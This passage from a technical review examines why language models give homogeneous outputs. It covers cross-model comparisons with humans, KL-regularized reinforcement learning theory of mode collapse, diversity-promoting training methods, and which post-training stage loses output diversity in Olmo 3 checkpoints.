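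The critics quote an earlier conclusion that the remedy has to come from training because min-p sampling failed to fix the problem. They doubt that min-p increases diversity at all, and tried rewording the prompt instead. When they told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery, its answers' embeddings were much more spread out. Among the answers that the labelling model could classify, the share with the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be chance. That fits the results of NoveltyBench, where asking for originality had a small effect.

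### Comparisons with people

Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, did collect human answers, though for short, highly structured tasks. They gave three standard creativity tests to 102 people and 22 models. The Alternative Uses Test asks for unusual uses of a common object, such as a fork. In Forward Flow, the participant starts with a word like "snow" and writes a chain of up to 20 words, each suggested by the one before. The Divergent Association Task asks for ten words that are as unrelated as possible.

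The main comparison used seven models from seven developers. It measured the embedding distance between the answers of each pair of models and each pair of people. The effect size in the table is the difference between the average distance for models and the average for people, divided by their pooled standard deviation. Psychologists usually call an effect size of 0.8 large.

| Test | Distance between models | Distance between people | Effect size |
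| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alternative Uses | 0.459 | 0.738 | 2.2 |
| Alternative Uses, one-word answers only | 0.708 | 0.850 | 1.1 |
| Forward Flow | 0.534 | 0.835 | 2.0 |
| Divergent Association | 0.665 | 0.819 | 1.4 |

Judged individually, the models' answers were about as original as people's. The models scored slightly higher than people on two of the tests and slightly lower on Forward Flow. But different models gave much the same answers, which someone who saw only one model's answers would have no reason to suspect.

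A substantial part of the gap between models and people in the second row of the table may come from phrasing. Models tend to phrase their uses alike, which makes their embeddings more similar. When Wenger and Kenett kept only the one-word uses, the gap halved, from 0.28 to 0.14. The gaps on the other two tests are harder to explain this way, since both models and people had to answer with a list of words.

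A system prompt that demanded bold answers and promised $200 for the top score raised the models' distance on Alternative Uses to 0.576, still well below the human figure. Five of Meta's Llama models were hardly closer to each other than the seven unrelated models were, so using models from different developers seems to add little variety. Wenger and Kenett reached the same overall conclusion in the peer-reviewed version, *Large language models are homogeneously creative* (2026).

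Some of the crowdworkers may have used chatbots themselves, which would have made people look more alike and the gap between people and models look smaller than it is. A more serious limitation for this question is that the seven models, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, are old, and none was a reasoning model.

### The One-Word Census

In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked models for one-word answers, which can be compared without embeddings. The October 2026 version covers 105 models and 96 prompts, such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only." Each model answered each prompt eight times at a requested temperature of 1. A program checked whether the words matched, so the comparison needed no similarity threshold.

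When the prompt was just to pick a word, 46% of answers were "serendipity" and 5% were "apple", the next most common. In 28 of the 96 categories, one answer made up at least 80% of the total. For example, the Sahara made up 99% of answers for deserts, and oak and hammer each made up 95% in their categories. In the median category, the most common answer made up 58%. Answers varied much more in some categories, such as virtues, where the most common answer, honesty, made up only 23%.

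Parikh scores each model by how surprising its answers are given everyone else's. The surprisal of an answer $a$, in bits, is

$$s(a) = -\log_2\frac{n(a)+1}{N+V}$$

where $n(a)$ is the number of times the other models gave that answer, $N$ is the total number of their answers, and $V$ is the number of different answers in the category. Suppose the other 104 models gave 832 answers, 790 of them "oak", and that ten different trees came up in all. Another "oak" then scores 0.09 bits, and a tree that nobody else named scores 9.7. Adding 1 to the count keeps the second figure finite. A model's overall score is the average over all its answers, and each extra bit means that the answers are half as likely among the other models. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest score, 1.00, and Microsoft's Phi-4 the highest, 5.30.

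A model can have a high surprisal score without varying its own answers. Claude Fable 5 named gouda as its cheese in all eight runs, which raised its score because most models said something else. Across the panel, however, models with higher surprisal tended to give more different answers per run, with a correlation of 0.85.

Parikh checked several simple explanations for the agreement. The one-word instruction isn't responsible in most cases, since "oak" was just as dominant when models could answer at any length. Painters were an exception, as "Picasso" led the one-word answers and Vincent van Gogh led the free answers. Models also don't simply give the most common word. "Potato" is more frequent in English than "carrot", but it made up only 4 of 828 vegetable answers. If models picked among the same answers in proportion to word frequency, the top answer would average 12% of the total,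 but it averaged 63%. Small and unusual models aren't the cause either, because the 87 models from major developers agreed slightly more than the full panel did.

Models that don give the most common answer tend to agree on the second choice. When models named a condiment other than ketchup, it was mustard 91% of the time. In an earlier round with 44 models, a request for an *unusual* fruit produced durian 44% of the time.

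Parikh compared the models with American undergraduates, using data that psychologists published in 2004. The students had listed as many members of each category as they could, and Parikh took the first item on each list. The models' answers were more concentrated than the students' in 18 of the 20 categories that appeared in both datasets. On average, the most common answer in a category made up 69% of the models' answers and 36% of the students'. For example, 31% of the students listed oak first among trees. One of the two exceptions was countries, where 66% of the students listed the United States first and the models almost never named it.

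Those percentages count each model up to eight times and each student once. When Parikh counted each model once, in the 14 categories with full data, the effective number of answers was 2.2 for the models and 8.9 for the students. Unlike the models, the students knew they would be writing a list, but that seems unlikely to explain a fourfold difference. A sample of people more varied than American undergraduates would probably widen the gap.

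The evidence that assistants concentrate on the same answers is strong for short choices but inconclusive for longer texts. A story involves thousands of choices, and models that all open in the same forest could still tell different stories. Determining how similar their longer texts are would require human texts written to the same prompts and a measure of shared ideas that matches human readers' judgments, and none of these studies has both.

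### Reasoning models in the census

Parikh's census provides little evidence about reasoning training because it doesn't compare reasoning-trained models with other models. Parikh left each model on its provider's default reasoning setting, so some models reasoned before answering and others did not.

It compares the default setting with thinking switched off for 25 models that let the user make that choice. The average surprisal was 1.54 bits on the default setting and 2.10 bits with thinking off, and 22 of the 25 models gave more conventional answers on the default setting. This counts against the idea that a chain of thought leads models away from the obvious answer, at least when nobody asks them to avoid it.

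The size of the difference is uncertain. Parikh scored the answers against those of other models on their default settings, and many of those models may also have been thinking. Answers given without thinking could look unusual partly because the reference answers came from models that thought. Both sides of the comparison also use the same trained model, so any effect of reasoning training on the model itself would be present in both.

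DeepSeek's models show how hard it is to separate the causes. R1 scored 1.92 bits, somewhat above the typical model. DeepSeek-V3-0324, an assistant from the same period, scored 1.61, and their uncertainty ranges overlap. The later V3.2 scored 3.23, the third highest on the panel. DeepSeek made V3.2 from the same base through continued training and a new reinforcement learning recipe. So post-training that includes reinforcement learning can end with a model that gives much less conventional answers. But DeepSeek changed several things at once, and much of the gap between V3.2 and V3-0324 disappeared at a requested temperature of 0.

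### Are models becoming more alike?

Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, found that newer models are more alike than older ones. If reasoning training restored variety on a large scale, newer models might instead be less alike. The study covered 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. Each model answered the 100 Infinity-Chat queries and an Alternative Uses Test with ten objects, once per prompt.

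Patel and colleagues sorted the models by release date into nine consecutive groups. Within each group they measured the embedding distance between models from different developers, and they fitted a straight line to the distances over time. The average distance fell from about 0.50 in the first group to below 0.40 in the last on Alternative Uses, but only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32 on the Infinity-Chat queries.

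Patel and colleagues repeated the analysis 1,000 times, picking one model at random for each developer in each group, and the line sloped downwards every time. The trend therefore doesn't depend on which model represents a developer, but it could depend on the few developers with models in the early groups, since they appear in every repetition. They also did not control for answer length or model size, and either could matter when the decline is as small as the one on Infinity-Chat.

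Parikh's data show a weaker trend. Within the release histories of six major developers, the correlation between release order and surprisal was −0.27, meaning that later models gave somewhat more conventional answers. But the mix of small, cheap models and large flagships changes over time, so Parikh also compared each release only with others of the same tier. The correlation then shrank to −0.12, which chance could easily produce. GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models became more conventional over time. Claude models did too at first, but several of the most recent ones were less conventional again.

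The two results can both be right because Patel and colleagues compare models with their contemporaries, while Parikh compares every model with a single pool from all periods. Imagine a pool of 100 models in which 70 older ones answer "apple", 20 older ones give various other fruits, and the 10 newest all answer "mango". Patel and colleagues' method would show complete convergence among the newest models. Parikh's method would show the same models as unconventional, because only a tenth of the pool answers "mango", giving it a surprisal of about 3.3 bits, compared with about half a bit for "apple".

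Parikh also follows each developer separately, so a new company can't affect the trend, whereas the set of developers in Patel and colleagues' analysis changes from one group to the next. If the new developers' models resemble the existing ones, perhaps because they were trained on similar data, the average distance falls even if no existing developer's models have changed. Differences in model size could also contribute to the decline Patel and colleagues found, much as they did to Parikh's before the correction.

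Neither trend shows a general return of variety, though reasoning training spread over the same years as many other changes, so the trends can't isolate its effect. On the Infinity-Chat queries, the decline in variety was most visible from 2025 onwards, after reasoning models had become common. Schaeffer and colleagues tested 15 models, including recent ones such as Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The average similarity between one model's answers to the same prompt was 0.805, about the same as Jiang and colleagues had reported for an older set of models.

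## Does theory predict that reinforcement learning narrows a model, and can a different reward prevent it?

Trends across released models can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, but its training objective is simple enough to solve mathematically. According to the solution, rewarding only correctness should leave the relative probabilities of correct answers unchanged, so it neither narrows their range nor restores any that earlier training suppressed. Theory predicts narrowing only from unequal rewards and from the way training approaches the solution.

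### The ideal result of training with a KL penalty

Take a single prompt. Let $p_{\text{ref}}(y)$ be the probability that the reference model gives the complete output $y$, and $r(y)$ the reward for that output. Training looks for the distribution $p$ that maximises

$$J(p)=\sum_y p(y)\,r(y)-\beta\sum_y p(y)\ln\frac{p(y)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

The first sum is the average reward. The second is the KL divergence of $p$ from the reference, which is 0 when the two are identical and positive otherwise, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving away. Since $r(y)$ equals $\beta\ln e^{r(y)/\beta}$, both sums fit under one logarithm:

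$$J(p)=-\beta\sum_y p(y)\ln\frac{p(y)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

The denominators don't add up to 1, but dividing them by their total, $Z$, gives a proper distribution:

$$p^*(y)=\frac{1}{Z}\,p_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

The objective is then $\beta\ln Z$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence of $p$ from $p^*$. $Z$ doesn't depend on $p$, and the divergence is never negative, so the best $p$ is $p^*$.

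Suppose a prompt has two correct answers, A and B. The reference model gives A with probability 0.45, B with probability 0.05, and a wrong answer otherwise. A correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0.

| | A | B | Wrong answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference model | 45% | 5% | 50% |
| Ideal result, $\beta=1$ | 65.8% | 7.3% | 26.9% |
| Ideal result, $\beta=0.5$ | 79.3% | 8.8% | 11.9% |
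| Ideal result, $\beta=0.05$ | 90% | 10% | almost 0 |

A weaker penalty removes more of the errors, but A stays nine times as likely as B in every row. This follows from dividing $p^*$ for one output by $p^*$ for another, which cancels $Z$:

$$\frac{p^*(y_1)}{p^*(y_2)}=\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\;e^{(r(y_1)-r(y_2))/\beta}$$

With equal rewards the exponential is 1, whatever the value of $\beta$.

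Suppose the original base model gave A and B equally often, and preference tuning produced the nine-to-one split. If RLVR starts from the tuned model and uses it as the reference, it ends at that same split. It cannot restore the even split because A and B earn the same reward. In principle, a developer could use the base model as the reference instead, and the ideal result would then be even.

Training still helps a user who wants to see both answers. B's share doubles from 5% to 10%, so the chance that it appears in ten samples rises from 40% to 65%. Ideal training would also push pass@k towards 100% on any training problem that the reference model can solve at all. If pass@k falls on such problems in practice, training must have stopped short of the ideal result or gone past it.

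### Unequal rewards

A small difference in reward can greatly change how often the model gives one answer relative to another. If A's reward is 0.1 higher than B's and $\beta$ is 0.05, the ratio of A's probability to B's grows by a factor of $e^{2}$, or about 7.4. A ratio of nine to one becomes 66 to one, and B's share of the correct answers drops to 1.5%. If B's reward is 0.1 higher instead, the ratio shrinks to 1.2 to one. Reward models give continuous scores, so two good poems will almost never get exactly the same reward.

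GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) make this their central argument in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, presented at ICLR 2026. At $\beta = 0.001$, which they describe as a commonly used value, a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the ratio by about $10^{43}$, so the best-scoring answer gets nearly all the probability. They attribute this collapse to the training objective itself, which the model has optimized correctly.

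Under the formula, a rarer answer with a higher reward becomes as probable as a likelier one when the reward gap equals $\beta$ times the difference in the logarithms of their reference probabilities. In the example, if B earns 0.1 more than A, it becomes the more probable answer once $\beta$ falls below about 0.046. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this in a small simulation with two good regions, where the formula predicted the switch at $\beta = 0.132$. The trained model gave more probability to one region at $\beta = 0.15$ and to the other at $\beta = 0.10$.

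*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) seems to reach the opposite conclusion, that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse. It relies on a proof that $p^*$ gives a nonzero probability to every output the reference model can produce. But an output with a probability of one in $10^{43}$ would satisfy that condition, and no user would ever see it.

When rewards are equal, however, "designed to mode collapse" is too strong, because the ideal result keeps whatever imbalance the reference model had and adds nothing to it. GX-Chen and colleagues' own experiment with equal rewards produced a more severe collapse. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, to output a random integer that was either 1 or 2, with full reward for both. Across several values of $\beta$ and several random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended with the model giving a single number. Most settled on 1,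 which the model had favoured from the start. The formula doesn't account for such a complete collapse unless that initial preference was overwhelming, and it can't explain why any run would settle on 2.

### How training overshoots

Part of the explanation is the way training moves. The simplest case has no KL penalty and a model with one adjustable score $z_i$ for each possible answer. The usual formula, called the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities $p_i$. If $\bar r$ is the average reward, calculus gives its slope with respect to each score:

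$$\frac{\partial \bar r}{\partial z_i}=p_i\,(r_i-\bar r)$$

Training raises each score in proportion to this slope. The logarithm of $p_i/p_j$ is just $z_i-z_j$, so over training time $t$ it changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p_i}{p_j}=p_i\,(r_i-\bar r)-p_j\,(r_j-\bar r)$$

Both correct answers in the example have a reward of 1. If $w$ is the current probability of a wrong answer, the average reward is $1-w$, and the rate becomes $w\,(p_A-p_B)$. This is positive as long as A is more likely than B. A gains faster because the model samples it more often, so training reinforces it more often. The effect fades as errors disappear, because a correct answer is then no better than average.

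It fades too slowly to keep B from becoming much rarer relative to A. If all the wrong answers are treated as one answer, both $e^{-z_B}-e^{-z_A}$ and the sum of the three scores stay constant during training, and together they determine the ratio of A to B at any error rate. If A starts out nine times as likely as B and 50% of answers are wrong, A is about 25 times as likely as B when errors have fallen to 10%, 80 times at 1% and 250 times at 0.1%. Dividing the advantages by their standard deviation, as DeepSeek did for R1-Zero, changes how fast this model trains but not the ratio it reaches at each error rate.

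Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, derived the same equation and concluded that maximising the average reward makes collapse inevitable. The equation is correct, but the objective only permits collapse, because every mixture of A and B has the same average reward. An update that raised each score by $r_i-\bar r$, without the factor $p_i$, would keep the ratio at nine to one. They also suggest that the ratio grows exponentially, but in this example it eventually grows roughly with the square root of training time. Finally, they say the equation holds with a KL penalty, but the penalty changes the objective, and in this simple model it eventually pulls the ratio back to that of the reference.

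In one demonstration, they trained a program to walk across a grid to either of two endpoints with equal rewards. There were 35 routes to the first endpoint and 7 to the second. With ordinary training, the program reached both early on but ended up going to the first nearly every time. This bears directly on reasoning models because chains of thought are routes to an answer in much the same sense. An answer that many different chains lead to therefore has an advantage unrelated to its quality.

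A real network may also be unable to represent the ideal result, $p^*$. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, show that as $\beta$ approaches 0, $p^*$ approaches the reference model with its wrong answers removed and the relative probabilities of the rest unchanged. A network probably can't reproduce that distribution exactly, so training can only approximate it. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that when $\beta$ is small, the approximation will be narrow. At a $\beta$ of 0.001, one extra percentage point of correctness offsets 10 units of KL divergence. Always giving the same answer adds only 10 units, even if the reference model produced that answer once in 22,000 tries. An answer that is slightly more likely to be correct can therefore displace all the others. The paper presents this as a qualitative prediction, not a measured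 effect.

Researchers disagree about whether a different divergence would help. KL divergence is asymmetric, and the usual version puts little weight on answers that the trained model leaves out. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) regard the reliance on this version as an oversight and propose alternatives. Kruszewski and colleagues trained a theorem-proving model towards the filtered distribution with a measure that penalises omissions more heavily. With 256 attempts per problem, it proved more theorems than models trained with the other methods they compared, but it succeeded less often on a single attempt. GX-Chen and colleagues doubt that reversing the penalty is enough. They point out that a sufficiently flexible model can match a varied target with either version, and that neither version makes a rare correct answer more likely relative to a common one with the same reward. These positions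 are compatible if real models fall well short of the ideal result, as the theorem-proving experiment suggests they do.

### Typicality bias

Preference tuning has a further problem. *Verbalized Sampling*, best known for a prompting method, argues that human raters prefer typical text even when it is no better. The paper models this typicality bias by adding a term to the true quality of an answer:

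$$r(y)=r_{\text{true}}(y)+\alpha\ln p_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

Here the reference is the base model, whose probability for a text serves as a measure of how typical the text is. A positive $\alpha$ means that raters reward typicality. Putting this reward into the formula for $p^*$ gives

$$p^*(y)\propto p_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\;e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/\beta}$$

Among equally good answers, preference tuning thus raises the reference probabilities to a power greater than 1, much as a lower temperature would. If $\alpha$ equals $\beta$, the power is 2, and a ratio of nine to one becomes 81 to one. If $\alpha$ is twice $\beta$, the power is 3, and the ratio becomes 729 to one. Later RLVR would reward these answers equally, so at best it would keep the ratio at that level.

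The evidence for the bias comes from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and for overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating, people tended to rate the more typical answer as more helpful. The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 using Llama 3.1 405B Base to measure typicality and 0.65 using GLM 4.5 Base, each with an uncertainty of 0.07.

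This makes the bias likely, though its size remains uncertain. Two answers rated equally correct can still differ in clarity or completeness, and a typical answer may be clearer, so part of the estimated $\alpha$ could be real quality. We also can't put 0.57 directly into the formula, because the researchers estimated it from the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. Reward models learn from ratings like these, so the result also makes it more likely that they favour common answers. Jiang and colleagues didn't test whether reward models do.

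### Rewarding rarity

The same formula suggests a remedy. If a reward for typicality raises the power above 1, a reward for rarity lowers it, and with $\alpha$ equal to $-\beta$ the power is 0, which makes all equally good answers equally likely. GX-Chen and colleagues' method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), does this for answers above a quality threshold. In each batch it finds the good answer $z$ that the reference model considers most probable, and gives every other good answer the reward

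$$\bar r(y)=r(z)+\beta\ln\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(z)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

In the example with $\beta=0.05$, B would earn a modest bonus of $0.05\ln 9$, or about 0.11, which is enough to change the ideal result from a nine-to-one imbalance to an even split. In the test with 1 and 2, many of the MARA runs ended up giving both numbers about equally often, while still learning the required format.

The idea also applies to uneven distributions. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) shows that when the reward is based on the logarithm of the ratio of target probability to reference probability, the ideal result of training is the target distribution. *MaD-RL* (2026) applies distribution matching where the target is known, and estimates the model's current distribution by counting its sampled answers. That would suit a die roll, where the right distribution is known,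 but not short stories, where nobody knows it.

MARA's results on open-ended prompts were much weaker. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on real chatbot conversations, using a reward model to score its responses. Then, on separate prompts, they counted functionally distinct answers, as NoveltyBench does. The table compares the model before this training, after GRPO (the group-based method that DeepSeek used for R1-Zero), and after the better of two versions of MARA.

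| | Before | GRPO | MARA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distinct answers | 4.01 | 3.96 | 4.62 |
| Embedding diversity | 0.220 | 0.193 | 0.193 |
| n-gram diversity (EAD) | 0.413 | 0.497 | 0.568 |
| Score from a second reward model | 1.17 | 1.32 | 1.60 |

Each count of distinct answers has a standard error of about 0.25, so the gain over GRPO could be partly due to chance. Embedding diversity did not recover. This may be because MARA evens out the probabilities of whole texts rather than ideas, so an idea with a thousand good phrasings gets a thousand times the probability of an idea with only one. The rise in n-gram diversity fits this explanation.

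Sinha and colleagues avoid the difficulty by grouping outputs that reach the same outcome. Their method, inverse probability scaling, divides each outcome's reward by its frequency in the current group of samples. In the simple softmax model, this cancels the factor $p_i$, and the probabilities become proportional to the rewards. A and B would get 50% each, and wrong answers would get 0%.

They tested this on puzzles with a complete list of valid solutions, using Gemma-3 4B, a small model from Google, and measured the share of valid solutions that the trained model's samples covered. With GRPO, the samples covered 16% for puzzles about cause and effect, 32% for reconstructing stacks of blocks and 9.5% for logical expressions. With the new reward, they covered 44%, 90% and 61%. The 44% came from the best of the 15 settings they tried, and the worst gave 18%. They compared their method with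 other training methods but not with the model before training, so the figures show that a different reward prevents much of the loss, but not whether it adds variety that the starting model lacked. The method also needs a program that can detect when two outputs are the same solution, and no such program exists for poems.

### Diverse Preference Optimization

A developer can also keep the training algorithm and change the training examples. Ordinary DPO contrasts the best-scoring answer with the worst. In *Diverse Preference Optimization*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) sample many answers to a prompt, then pick the most unusual answer from those near the top score and the least unusual from those near the bottom. DPO then trains the model to prefer the first to the second. Unusual can mean that the model gives the answer a low probability, that its words are rare among the samples,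 or that a language model rates it as different. A threshold controls how far below the best score an answer may fall and still count as good.

In their first test, they asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to invent a person with a first name, a city of birth and an occupation. Any output in the required format earned a reward of 1, so this is another case of equal, checkable rewards. They drew 10,000 outputs from each model and, for each attribute, divided the number of different values by the number of valid outputs. The last column below is the product of the two before it, expressed as the number of different values per 10,000 attempts and averaged over the attributes.

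| Model | Valid outputs | Different values per valid output | Different values per 10,000 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama before training | 45.5% | 24.1% | about 1,100 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 1.2% | about 120 |
| Llama after DPO | 100% | 8.5% | about 850 |
| Llama after the new method | 99.8% | 54.1% | about 5,400 |

Both trained models in the table learned "online", from outputs they generated during training. By Lanchantin and colleagues' measure, DPO removed about two thirds of the variety. Much of that drop is an artefact, because a model with more valid outputs repeats itself more often, which lowers the ratio. The last column shows a real but smaller loss. The gain from the new method is large on either measure, and a reward model scored its personas about as highly as DPO's. But the training and the test used the same single prompt, so the result shows that training can make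 the answers to a given question more varied, not that the model became more varied in general.

The second test did use new prompts. The model had to list five words for a story with a given title, and it was trained on 5,000 titles and tested on 1,000 others. At one threshold setting, its lists had 74.6% more unique words than the DPO model's but a 6.4% lower quality score. For the title "The Eyes of the World", sixteen lists from the DPO model contained 31 different words, with "witness" appearing 11 times. The new model's lists contained 58 different words and had the same average quality score.

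The 74.6% increase applies to the word lists, though the paper's abstract calls it an increase in story diversity. To get full stories, Lanchantin and colleagues had the original Llama model write a paragraph from each list. Stories from the new lists had about 15% more unique words than stories from the DPO lists, and 6% more than stories from the untrained model's lists. Only part of the variety in the lists carried over to the stories. These measures count single words, so they don't show whether the plots differed.

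### Rewarding diversity and quality together

A model rewarded separately for diversity could raise its score by writing nonsense. *Jointly reinforcing diversity and quality in language model generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a method called DARLING, which multiplies a diversity score by a quality score. The diversity score is an answer's average semantic distance from the other answers in its group, so it is zero only if the answer matches every one of them. An answer of zero quality gets no reward however original it is, whereas adding the scores would let a model make up for bad writing with strangeness. Higher diversity can still make up for somewhat lower quality, since a quality of 0.5 with a diversity of 0.8 gets the same reward as a quality of 0.8 with a diversity of 0.5.

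*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) uses a quality threshold to limit that trade. In its method, MoDA, a hidden instruction assigns the model one of six numbered roles, without describing them, and each role answers the same prompt. Every answer earns a reward for quality. If its quality exceeds the threshold, it also earns a reward for its embedding distance from the nearest of the other five answers. The threshold depends on how well the original model did on that prompt in five attempts. The method uses the nearest answer because, with an average distance, five identical answers would still be rewarded for their distance from one outlier. Penalties for excessive length, switching language and bad formatting discourage the model from using these as easy ways to make its answers different.

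The researchers trained Qwen3-8B this way. When asked for a shade of blue 100 times, the trained model named 40 different shades, compared with 18 for the original. Across four tests of open-ended tasks, with thinking off, embedding diversity rose by 155.5% and a Vendi-type score by 94%. Average accuracy on seven general tests, including mathematics and factual questions, rose by 10.3 percentage points. On held-out prompts from Infinity-Chat, embedding diversity was 0.482, compared with 0.274 for the best model they trained with Lanchantin and colleagues' method. The embedding figures probably overstate MoDA's gains, since its reward is itself an embedding distance. The Vendi-type score, 4.4 compared with 2.86 for the same Lanchantin-method model, is somewhat less open to this objection only if it measures similarity differently.

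MoDA produces varied answers only when the user or the software supplies role numbers. Without them, the model returns to its standard behaviour, which the researchers present as an advantage for factual questions. So the method doesn't restore variety when the same prompt is repeated without role numbers. It teaches the model to answer differently when a meaningless label changes, and the software provides the randomness by changing the label. A chain of thought could provide that randomness instead if its early words varied enough, but an ordinary correctness reward doesn't train the model to vary them.

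### Untrained prompts and unsampled answers

The formula for $p^*$ applies to prompts that appear in training. RLVR on mathematics doesn't reward jokes, so the objective doesn't specify how the model's jokes should change, but they change anyway because the same network produces both the jokes and the mathematics. A model that learns to consider several approaches to a proof might also consider several punchlines, or it might learn to commit quickly to the most promising idea on every kind of prompt. Both outcomes are consistent with the theory. None of these experiments measures how varied a model's answers to open-ended prompts are after training on mathematics, which is the measurement needed to tell whether reasoning training restores diversity.

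Even on trained prompts, a reward can only act on answers that the model produces. With 16 samples per prompt, as in R1-Zero's training, an answer with a probability of 5% is missing from 44% of groups. An answer with a probability of 0.1% appears in about one group in 63, and one with a probability of one in a million appears in about one group in 62,500. Bonuses for rarity can save the 5% answer, but the model may never sample an answer that preference tuning has almost eliminated, in which case no bonus can reinforce it.

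Changing where the samples come from may therefore be as important as changing the reward. *SAGE* (2026) reshapes the reference distribution with a guide function that widens the set of solutions training can reach, and reports gains in both single-attempt accuracy and pass@k on hard mathematics. The original base model would be another natural source of samples, since it still gives the lost answers reasonable probabilities. Ordinary RLVR on a finished assistant instead samples from the already narrowed distribution.

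## Which training stage loses the diversity, and does the reasoning stage return any of it?

In the pipelines that researchers have checked stage by stage, models lose most of their output diversity during supervised fine-tuning, before any reinforcement learning, and the reasoning stage restores little or none of it. The most detailed evidence comes from Olmo 3, whose developers released a checkpoint after every stage, so anyone can sample the model just before and just after RLVR.

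### Three training lines from one base model

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, by Constantinos Karouzos, Xingwei Tan and Nikolaos Aletras, compares 13 Olmo 3 checkpoints with 7 billion parameters each. One is the base model, and the other 12 were trained from it along three lines.

The Think line produces a reasoning model through SFT, then DPO, then RLVR. Its SFT used about 2.3 million reasoning examples from two earlier reasoning models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The Instruct line produces an assistant that answers directly. It had the same three stages, but its SFT examples contained no reasoning and came from more sources, including several GPT models. The RL-Zero line consists of six models that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, on mathematics, code, instruction following or general tasks.

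Karouzos and colleagues gave every model 15 tasks, ranging from news summaries and programming to stories and contested values. They sampled 16 answers per prompt at a temperature of 0.6 and deleted the reasoning before scoring, so the results cover only the final answers. The table shows how mean pairwise embedding distance changed at each stage, in percentage points of the base model's level.

| Line | SFT | DPO | RL | Kept at the end |
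| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

### What the reasoning stage returned

The +4 for Think is the most direct measure of recovery, because that model had already been through SFT and preference tuning when RLVR began. Those stages had removed 66 points, so RLVR returned about 6% of the loss. Diversity rose by 11 points on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, 9 on Alpaca (general instructions) and 1 on PRISM (prompts about contested values), but fell by another point on story prompts.

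The gain looks more like a reversal of DPO than a return to the base model's variety. Averaged over the 15 tasks, the distance was 0.120 after SFT, 0.104 after DPO and 0.117 after RLVR, against 0.323 for the base model. Some quality scores also changed after DPO and returned to their earlier level after RLVR. GPT-4.1 mini, acting as judge, preferred the model's Alpaca answers to the base model's 84% of the time after SFT, 95% after DPO and 84% after RLVR. The RLVR stage had no KL penalty, so its objective did not keep the model near its post-DPO state. RLVR may therefore be able to undo light, recent preference tuning while leaving the much larger loss from SFT in place. But the developers released only one run of each stage, so it is unknown whether a second run would reproduce a change as small as 4 points.

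In the Instruct line, the same RLVR method reduced diversity by an average of 5 points. About half of that drop comes from one task, the grade-school math set GSM8K, where DPO had raised diversity by 21 points and RLVR then cut it by 37. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that Think's diversity was already as low as it could go, while Instruct's could still fall. But the gap was small when RLVR began, with Think at 34% of the base model's diversity and Instruct at 39%. Think also reasoned before answering and Instruct did not, which could explain the opposite effects just as well.

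### Why RL-Zero's 93% is weaker evidence than it looks

The RL-Zero models can't show recovery, because they were trained directly from the base model and had no lost diversity to recover. They can show that reinforcement learning on reasoning doesn't have to cause the loss, but they are a weak test even of that, because the training changed them so little. On GSM8K, the base model got 56% of first answers right and the six RL-Zero models got between 50% and 61%, compared with 93% for the finished Think model and 80% for Instruct. On story prompts, the judge preferred RL-Zero's stories to the base model's about half the time, compared with 97% for Think and Instruct. A model that still behaves much like its base should also be about as varied. DeepSeek's R1-Zero improved far more in training and moved much further from its starting point.

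The results are more mixed on tasks where RL-Zero had an effect. On Alpaca, three of the six models lost about half of the base model's diversity, with distances between 0.155 and 0.178, compared with 0.319 for the base and 0.146 for the finished Think model. The judge preferred the answers of one of the three, trained on general tasks, to the base model's 77% of the time, so reinforcement learning alone can apparently produce the familiar trade-off in which quality rises and diversity falls.

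On HumanEval, a set of Python problems, a code model with longer training solved 67% of the problems on its first attempt. The mean distance between its correct programs was 0.071, compared with 0.123 for the base model. But the base model solved few problems, and the study gives its solve rate as 1.6% in one table and 18% in another, so the comparison is unreliable.

In the Olmo study, the model rewarded for following instructions kept 99% of the base model's diversity, and one rewarded for working code kept 88%. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that more specific rewards reduce diversity more. But on the eight tasks outside mathematics, code and factual questions, the two code models kept 85% and 94%, a gap almost as large as the one between the two kinds of reward.

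### Errors, correct answers and voting

Some of the variety that Think lost came from wrong answers. On GSM8K, the distance between answers fell by 0.121 from the base model to the finished Think model, and the distance between correct answers fell by 0.085, so about 70% of the loss remains when only correct answers are compared. On IFEval, a set of instructions with checkable requirements such as a word limit, 95% of the loss remains.

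The study's summary figures differ slightly, at 57% to 64% for mathematics, 83% for IFEval and less than 10% for HumanEval. For MBPP, another set of Python tasks, the text gives 38%, but the accompanying table implies about 65%.

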